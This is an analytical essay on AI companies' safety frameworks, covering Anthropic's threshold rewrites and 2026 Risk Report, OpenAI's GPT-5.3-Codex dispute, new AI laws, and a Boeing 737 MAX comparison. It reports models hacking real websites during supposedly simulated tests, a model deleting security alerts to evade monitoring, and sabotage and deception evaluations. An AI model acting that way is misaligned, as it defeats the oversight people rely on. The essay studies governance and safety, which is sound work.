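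Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. This is a good argument against false reassurance, but it does not show that an enforceable trigger would be a bad idea, because the old policy's central weakness was that Anthropic could change it.

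### Did Anthropic rewrite thresholds when they became inconvenient?

Mowshowitz predicts that Anthropic and its competitors will change a threshold or find a way round it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it is technically below it. Both predictions can be checked against the companies' record.

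The decision to withhold Mythos Preview fits the second half of the prediction. So, more loosely, does the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 before Anthropic knew whether it was necessary. Several of the policy's revisions fit the first half:

| Date | The situation | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It had missed a three-month testing deadline by three days | Extended the interval to six months |
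| May 2025 | It was about to apply ASL-3 for the first time | Excluded more kinds of insider from the security standard |
| February 2026 | It was struggling to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Replaced that threshold with a higher one |
| May 2026 | It had conceded that Mythos Preview met the literal wording of the threshold for new weapons | Reworded the threshold |

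Each change eased a requirement that had recently become difficult to meet or was about to take effect. The timing alone doesn't prove a bad motive, since a company often discovers that a rule is badly written only when it tries to apply it. Anthropic also published its changes and gave reasons for most of them. In February it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for requiring one.

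In February, the new-weapons threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since May, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A well-funded team must be able to use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, from design to deployment. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models might significantly help the relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

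The new wording is more precise, and part of it is stricter. The old threshold required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, while the new one includes comparable damage. But Mowshowitz worries that the new wording covers only one way a model could help, by replacing scarce experts.

Keeping the old wording would probably have placed little practical burden on Anthropic. Crossing the threshold obliges the company only to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share what it learns with policymakers. But Anthropic would also have had to discuss how its safeguards compared with its own recommendation for the industry, which calls for security against state-level theft. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's security was still at ASL-3, which did not aim to stop states. The rewording therefore mainly spared Anthropic the awkwardness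 of admitting that its security fell short of its own recommendation.

The charge largely describes what Anthropic does, although the company's decisions about individual models have mostly been cautious. One remedy would be to apply the old wording to existing models and the new wording only to later ones. Anthropic could then correct a bad threshold without exempting the model that exposed the problem.

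### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It was the first full test of the new approach since much more capable models arrived. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model it called Model 2, which appeared more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release it.

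The rise in the misalignment rating, from very low to low, shows what an overall judgement can add. Anthropic thought its detailed arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it raised the rating because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. In some of these tests, models that were supposed to be in a simulation had access to the real internet, and Mowshowitz counts three incidents in which they hacked real websites.

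A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress adds details from the company's own replies. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, Mythos 5 identified that publishing a piece of software would be an attack if its environment were real, then concluded that the environment was simulated.

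These incidents were a good reason to trust the detailed arguments less. Several of the arguments assumed that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, and it had just failed to notice some for three months. If the rating had depended strictly on the written arguments, it would not have reflected this failure.

The new rating is hard to interpret, though. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has no strict definitions of very low, low and medium. Without them, outsiders can argue with a rating but cannot show that it is wrong. Mowshowitz would be inclined to choose medium, and also points out an inconsistency, since the total risk could hardly have been very low when Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low.

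The dispute inside Anthropic over the rating became public through a review written by Mythos 5. Anthropic gave a copy of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also wrote that one section was too reassuring, that there had been repeated failures to keep certain material out of the training data, and that Anthropic should not have fully redacted an especially informative incident. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them alongside the draft.

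This was more than the policy required, but it is a poor substitute for a dissent record. Readers don't know who disagreed, what their reasons were or why one side prevailed. The reviewer was also one of the models whose risk Anthropic was assessing. The Trust could have requested an outside review but had not.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February, and was less confident in its conclusion than before. Its clearest tests were saturated, and Claude was writing a large majority of the code in its products. In a newer test, models had to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The test excluded problems that Mythos Preview could handle reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

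Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It stressed that a doubling was an early warning. The danger it feared most was a single year of AI progress equivalent to multiplying training resources by between a thousand and ten billion. It is therefore reasonable not to panic at a doubling, but the warning is useful only if the company is prepared to say when the doubling has happened.

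### The filters that were switched off

The most striking disclosure was that Anthropic's ASL-3 filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages.

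Outside suppliers had vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these suppliers could not have screened out even people with basic skills who wanted to make a known type of weapon. It thought such a person could probably have got a job with one of the suppliers, for instance as a red-teamer, who tries to provoke dangerous answers.

Anthropic used another model to search the exchanges, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world danger.

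That conclusion is plausible, but the check was weakest where Anthropic thought an attacker might hide. Only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts were read, although reading the rest would not have taken long. Even if all 30 were harmless, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been concerning, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Someone might have found the fault much sooner by sending a forbidden test question through every route to the model and checking that the filter blocked and logged it. This test would have required no judgement about how dangerous the model was. But it would have covered only the routes its designers remembered, and Anthropic admitted that in February it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A better check would start from records of all traffic reaching the model and look for any that had not passed through a filter.

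The fault lasted about nine months under the old policy and about two under the new one. The fixed trigger had worked, in that Anthropic had decided to apply ASL-3, but nobody then made sure that the safeguards were running everywhere. Anthropic's overall judgement in February did not protect any better, because it rested on the same mistaken belief that they were. Anthropic has since changed its February rating for biological risk from very low to low, and said that the discovery is a reason to think other, similar failures are more likely.

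### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI has kept its High and Critical thresholds but has also moved towards written arguments about overall safety. The changes followed another containment failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company now handles such models. It has introduced safety cases, which were only an aspiration two months earlier. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A safety case prepared for one of these reviews can hold a model back, whereas an Anthropic Risk Report may appear months after a launch.

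The difference is smaller in practice. Anthropic also reviews its most capable models before staff can use them widely, and it first used Model 2 only in places with better controls. But Mowshowitz notes that this review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among key staff. Either company could turn a staged review into a formality if the people in charge had already decided to go ahead.

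OpenAI has also described some controls precisely enough to check. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Deciding whether a safety case is convincing still takes judgement, but a reviewer could test the halt system by giving the order and timing the response, and Anthropic's contractor platforms needed a test of that kind.

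## GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over what a published safety rule required

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog of AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the rule. A new California law had just made such frameworks binding, so OpenAI could be fined if the group's reading was correct.

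OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three hacking tests, each with its own threshold. A model had to pass all three to count as having High capability, but passing them did not prove it had that capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. In simulated network attacks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI had no proof that the model had High capability but could no longer rule it out, so it applied safeguards against misuse. These included a monitor for dangerous hacking requests and identity checks for people who often made them.

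The dispute concerned a different danger, which was that the model might work against OpenAI while the company's own staff were using it.

### The disputed wording

Three passages in the April 2025 version of the framework bear on the question:

| Part of the framework | Wording | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Calls for safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy | The critics' |
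| Risks of High cybersecurity | Models that could bypass OpenAI's controls are a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Response to long-range autonomy | Calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Disputable |

Long-range autonomy here means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

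Critics read the rule as requiring the misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could be read that way. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in future versions. The same system card announced the model's safety results, so outsiders learned of OpenAI's interpretation only after the company had relied on it.

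Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria did not look ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Mowshowitz and Adler reached the same conclusion, according to the Midas Project's own account (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The heading above the safeguards calls them "guidelines", and OpenAI tells its staff to choose safeguards by working out how each risk could come about. If a model needs long-range autonomy to escape the company's controls, it makes some sense to require protection only when the model has that autonomy.

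However, the structure of the framework favours the critics' reading. Cybersecurity is the only category whose High level lists safeguards against misalignment. A separate entry on long-range autonomy already covers models that combine that ability with a High rating in any category. If OpenAI had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for those models, it would have had little reason to list the safeguards under cybersecurity too.

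The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent reading published in April 2025, ten months before the release, said that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This suggests that the critics' reading was the more natural one, though the rule was less clear than some of them claimed.

### Whether the model could act alone

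Even on OpenAI's reading, the company still had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated it in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public test of command-line tasks.

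The other evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one simulation, the attack set off security alerts that prevented the model from finishing. The model found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. It was following OpenAI's instruction to evade defences, but the disputed safeguard was meant for models that could bypass monitoring.

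Other results supported OpenAI. The model solved none of the harder, multi-stage attack challenges run by Irregular, a security company. Apollo Research found that it rarely deceived people covertly. When Apollo explicitly told it to sabotage another model's training, it scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for its predecessor, though the tasks were short and the setting was simple. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model is unable to do.

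OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. Suppose it had thought there was a 30% chance that the model was High in cybersecurity and a 30% chance that it had long-range autonomy. It would have treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no clear evidence of it. OpenAI published no such percentages, and may have thought autonomy much less likely. But a company has more reason to be cautious about an ability when it has no robust test for it, because a poor test can easily miss the ability.

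OpenAI could have made the same argument more carefully under the framework, which allows a developer's case for its misalignment safeguards to include the claim that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. It could have accepted the critics' reading and made that claim in a Safeguards Report, the document that sets out its protections and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to decide whether the evidence about autonomy was good enough.

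A Safeguards Report on internal use would have been hard to write. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, and thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring reviewed activity afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened, and OpenAI conceded that it would not have been adequate for such a report. The company would have had to rely largely on tests of autonomy that it did not consider robust.

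OpenAI followed its own judgement and put the model on sale. The system card records the company's interpretation of the rule and several weaknesses in its evidence, which is more than many companies would have published. It doesn't record whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group disagreed.

### After the release

California is not publicly known to have ruled on the complaint. The state Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

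The same safeguard came up again in July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment protections for large-scale internal use. The incident showed why the framework had a rule about internal use, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous in February.

In August OpenAI described stronger monitoring for Astra. OpenAI said it covered every use in which the model could take actions, including training, and could trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. This was much closer to what the critics had wanted in February. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

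### What California's law requires

The Californian law is the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. As Nolan describes it, major AI companies must publish a framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophic risks, and then follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids companies from making misleading statements about whether they are complying. The Attorney General enforces the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher.

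The law lets a company decide most of what its safety framework says. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the requirement as adopting a voluntary plan of one's choice, changing it as needed, "but not violating or lying about it". OpenAI could therefore have avoided most of the dispute by rewording its framework before the release. Critics might still have objected to the weaker rule, but they would have found it much harder to accuse the company of breaking it.

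A regulator therefore has to interpret a text written by the company it is judging. In disputes over insurance contracts, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Treating safety frameworks the same way would give developers a reason to write clearly, but it could also encourage them to promise less.

New York and the European Union have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Act as passed in 2024 let the European Commission begin fining them in August 2026. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

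### How the European code combines tests and judgement

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It calls for signatories to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, but also for open-ended testing and a written justification for going ahead.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet both the Code and SB 53, describes how this works in practice:

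1. OpenAI defines tiers of risk in advance for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It is still exploring how to define a tier for harmful manipulation.
2. Before a release, it runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it has already chosen.
3. It adds evidence from sources such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and makes a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached a new tier.
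4. It considers whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, allowing a safety margin.
5. It writes down why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop being valid.

A safety margin allows for errors in the tests. For example, if a score of 80% marks a dangerous level and the test could be wrong by 10 percentage points, a careful developer would act once a model scored 70%. OpenAI's own example is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot rule that out.

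The written justification could be most useful in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI might have written that internal use was acceptable because the model could not work alone for long periods, and that this justification would no longer hold if the model completed, say, a 20-hour task without help. Outsiders could then have argued about whether the evidence supported that assumption. Reed and colleagues found that, in their 2025 reports, developers did not state what would invalidate their conclusions about chemical and biological risk.

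The method still leaves the main decision to the developer, who chooses the tiers, the margin and what counts as acceptable. A written justification helps outsiders only if they can read it, and OpenAI does not promise to publish every justification in full. It says it documents its assessments in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards or similar documents.

### Why a developer might prefer a vague rule

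A precise rule is easier to enforce because anyone can see when a company breaks it. Once a framework has legal force, a company has a reason to make its promises vague, or to move the precise ones somewhere the law doesn't apply. Gallagher argues that Anthropic has already done this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework for it that Gallagher calls much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them.

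Two other cases Gallagher describes show how a rule's precision affects a dispute over it. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. One week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The conflict was obvious, and xAI could defend itself only by arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

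Google's framework was vaguer, requiring new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for harder reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had also carried out additional ones. Critics could argue that such a large improvement was material, but Google had never set a numerical threshold for a "material" increase.

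A numerical limit therefore makes a breach easier to see, although a company can still dispute which models the rule covers. It can also encourage a company to aim for a score that barely passes. xAI's 49% may be a coincidence or a real improvement in honesty, but the score alone doesn't show which.

The fines themselves are probably too small to explain much of this behaviour. Suppose that building a missing safeguard would delay a launch and cost a company $20 million. If the company launched without it, the chance of a $1 million fine might be 80% under a clear rule and 10% under a vague one, for expected costs of $800,000 and $100,000. Launching on time would be far cheaper than waiting in both cases, and the vague rule would save the company only $700,000.

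Gallagher makes a similar point about deterrence, noting that OpenAI was worth $730 billion. But small fines also weaken the claim that companies write vague rules to avoid being fined. Companies probably worry more about bad publicity and an official finding that they broke the law, both of which are more likely when the rule is clear.

Gallagher would prefer that someone other than the developers write the standards. In American financial reporting, an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, so a company does not write the rules its auditors apply. Gallagher also reports an opposing view from the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength because AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. That pace is a good reason to keep detailed technical tests out of legislation, but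 an expert body could update its tests more often than a legislature.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Before May 2026, the Midas Project could treat the Preparedness Framework as the document that bound OpenAI under SB 53. OpenAI now names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one the Californian law requires. The company's announcement describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

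| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| High capability in cybersecurity, or Tier 2 | Lists security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Requires "appropriate" measures to bring risk to an acceptable level |
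| Critical capability in cybersecurity, or Tier 3 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No fixed trigger for a halt; OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Manipulation of people | Outside the framework | Included, with an approach still under development |

The legal document covers more kinds of harm than the Preparedness Framework, and much smaller disasters. It includes manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the Framework in 2025. The law has therefore widened the range of risks that OpenAI formally considers. But the document is less specific about what the company must do when a model becomes dangerous. Its cybersecurity tiers closely follow the Framework's High and Critical thresholds, but it omits the lists of safeguards that went with them.

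The missing parts include the disputed rule about misalignment. The nearest equivalent is a set of tiers for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. A model reaches the middle tier if it is broadly equivalent to an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. This tier is harder to reach than a High rating in cybersecurity, and reaching it doesn't automatically trigger a particular safeguard.

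A complaint like the Midas Project's would probably be harder to bring under the new framework. A lawyer could still point out that OpenAI says the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, but describing a practice may not make it legally binding. OpenAI's legal team oversees changes to the new framework. The company is free to weaken it, but must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days.

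The separation has some advantages. If every voluntary promise became a legal duty, companies might delete their most ambitious ones. Keeping two documents lets OpenAI experiment with strict rules of its own while the law sets a minimum. OpenAI made the change three months after the dispute, but it also needed a document for the European code, so the timing does not prove that it wanted to escape the old wording. But the public now has to trust OpenAI to keep some of its most specific commitments voluntarily.

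### What British MPs want to change

The United Kingdom has no law for frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation and has no power to regulate them. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that this arrangement does not guarantee access to models before release or any action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

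The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to have the final say on which risks society should accept. Developers now largely decide this themselves. The report lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of official definitions of acceptable harm, of safety evidence before release, and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee promises recommendations on each gap.

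It also calls for independent checks of developers' safety claims and better controls on training and internal use. These would matter most in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the disputed safeguard applied inside the company. An official with access to the model could have examined the evidence on autonomy and decided whether it was good enough. In February, OpenAI made that decision itself, and its critics had to work from the system card.

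The committee does not think rules about known dangers will be enough. It suggests combining them with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and international agreements, because it expects each approach to have limits if the government relies on it alone. A general duty could cover a hazard that nobody had listed, but someone would have to judge whether a developer had done enough. Compliance with targeted rules would be easier to check, but the rules would become outdated more easily.

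British law would also have limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could block a product from its own market, but it would have much less influence over how an American company used a model internally.

Before the report came out, the government had not committed to new legislation. In September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The closest the government has come so far to responding to the report was on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered MPs' questions. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

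Burnham set out four principles. Humans should keep control of AI and be able to intervene when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, possibly working inside AI companies, should check whether developers are managing the risks. Policy should aim to get the most benefit from AI and keep powerful models out of the wrong hands.

Byrne welcomed the principles as similar to the committee's own, but asked whether companies would accept them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that the government had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought intervention was needed. The principles support independent checking, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk or establish who has the final say if the independent experts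 think a model is unsafe and its developer wants to release it.

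## Boeing 737 MAX: certified as compliant, and unsafe

In American aviation, a public regulator already has the kind of final say that British MPs want their government to have over AI. No airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157. Before both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

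Two investigations explain how the aircraft passed certification. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. It reports that Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations.

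### How an airliner gets certified

The FAA publishes detailed airworthiness standards on matters such as stalls, controls and cockpit warnings. For each standard, the manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, such as a calculation, a simulator session or a test flight. FAA guidance describes methods the agency normally accepts. If a design raises an unusual question, the FAA and the manufacturer negotiate an answer in a document called an issue paper. Someone then examines the evidence and finds that the design complies.

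That person often works for the manufacturer. American law lets the FAA delegate findings to company staff, and most aviation authorities do something similar. Boeing calls these staff authorised representatives. It had about 1,500 people in its delegated organisation, and the FAA office overseeing them had 45, including 24 engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to delegation on this scale as long as the regulator stayed well informed.

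Under section 21.21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the FAA must make two findings before it certifies a new design. The first is that the design meets the applicable standards, or that other factors provide "an equivalent level of safety" where it does not. The second is that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe" for its intended category. The Code still required both findings in February 2026.

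The first finding mostly involves working through a checklist, while the second requires open-ended judgement. Under this wording, the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft that meets every standard. But the section gives no method for reaching the second finding, and the standards behind the first create a huge amount of work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the process focused on many small details and might leave little opportunity to consider the whole. Some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them.

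The MAX was also an update to a design from 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule. The rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address their combined effects.

### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), this led Boeing to add the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. MCAS responded to a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

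Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that are rare on passenger flights, and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and could activate repeatedly.

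Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick.

### Compliant on paper, wrong in substance

MCAS got through certification in a series of steps, each of which had some justification in the rules or in accepted practice:

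| Step | Why it passed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the system | Boeing presented MCAS as a change to the existing speed trim system | It used the stabiliser in a new way, and could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose |
| Rating the hazard | The calculated chance of a hazardous failure was low enough | The calculation borrowed a figure meant for choosing test flights |
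| Predicting the pilots' response | FAA guidance for test flights implied four seconds | The reviewers found no studies supporting that figure |
| Testing recovery from a misplaced stabiliser | Boeing tested three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees | MCAS moved at 0.27 degrees per second, or 0.81 degrees in the same time |
| Extending MCAS to low speeds | Boeing considered the high-speed case critical and had already analysed it | Boeing did not update the safety assessment for the stronger version |
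| Relying on one sensor | The sensors were the same as on the previous 737, so they fell outside the review of changes | A false reading could now set off MCAS |

The hazard rating shows how a calculation can meet a numerical standard without making the aircraft safer. Engineers rate each possible failure by its consequences, and the worse the consequences, the rarer the failure has to be. A "hazardous" failure must have a probability of no more than one in 10 million per hour of flight. For MCAS, Boeing's assessment also counted a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system itself could therefore have a failure probability of one in 10,000 per hour, 1,000 times the limit, and still meet the target. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that including the one-in-1,000 chance was not a standard industry approach.

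The four-second assumption mattered even more. Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to allow one second to recognise a malfunction and three more before reacting. Manufacturers used these times to predict how airline pilots would react, although test pilots know which fault is coming. In four seconds MCAS would move the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees (4 × 0.27), which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The three-second figure dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to react, even when they expected the event.

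Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, though Boeing had no specific duty to do so.

The 2016 redesign made a slow pilot response much more dangerous. At 0.27 degrees per second, the original MCAS would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have faced no more movement than one who took four. The new version took about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees. A pilot who needed ten seconds would face more than twice as much movement as the four-second assumption allowed for.

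Boeing also concluded that several unwanted MCAS activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position after each. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

Boeing might have caught the problem if it had analysed what a single false angle-of-attack reading would do after MCAS was added. It had earlier examined the loss of one sensor while the other gave false readings, and rated this combination catastrophic. Because that was already the worst rating, Boeing did not redo the analysis after adding MCAS. It therefore never examined the milder and more likely case of one false reading, which would now activate MCAS and set off confusing warnings at the same time. Analysing only the worst case is sensible if the protection against it also covers lesser cases, but here the protection was the low chance of two sensors failing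 together, which did not cover the failure of one.

### The engineers who asked

Some Boeing employees came close to identifying the fault. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot, an employee asked about false readings and was told that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash.

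Another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. Boeing reviewed the concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. This is the clearest instance of Boeing checking compliance instead of judging whether the system was safe.

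The doubts never reached the people who could have refused certification. The authorised representatives were supposed to act for the FAA, but no rule required them to pass on concerns that Boeing had dismissed. The project's chief engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee that he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers and had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the ten-second test.

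Expert judgement also failed. Boeing relied heavily on test pilots to judge how its systems would work together, and its test pilots were among those who discounted the June 2016 concerns. Test pilots knew a great deal about flying, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that they were not typical of the pilots who would fly the MAX.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Hours after Boeing approved the more powerful version in 2016, its chief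 technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Boeing disputes part of this account. It told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded MCAS many times and that FAA staff had seen it working during test flights. Some FAA test pilots did know about the expansion, but they did not tell the FAA offices responsible for training and for overseeing Boeing.

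### Was the MAX compliant?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that as systems become more complex, "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". It recommended making safety the aim of the design, with compliance as a by-product. The House committee said that the crashes of a compliant aircraft were clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The FAA had found gaps in what Boeing told it about MCAS, but no "noncompliances", in an unfinished internal review after the first crash.

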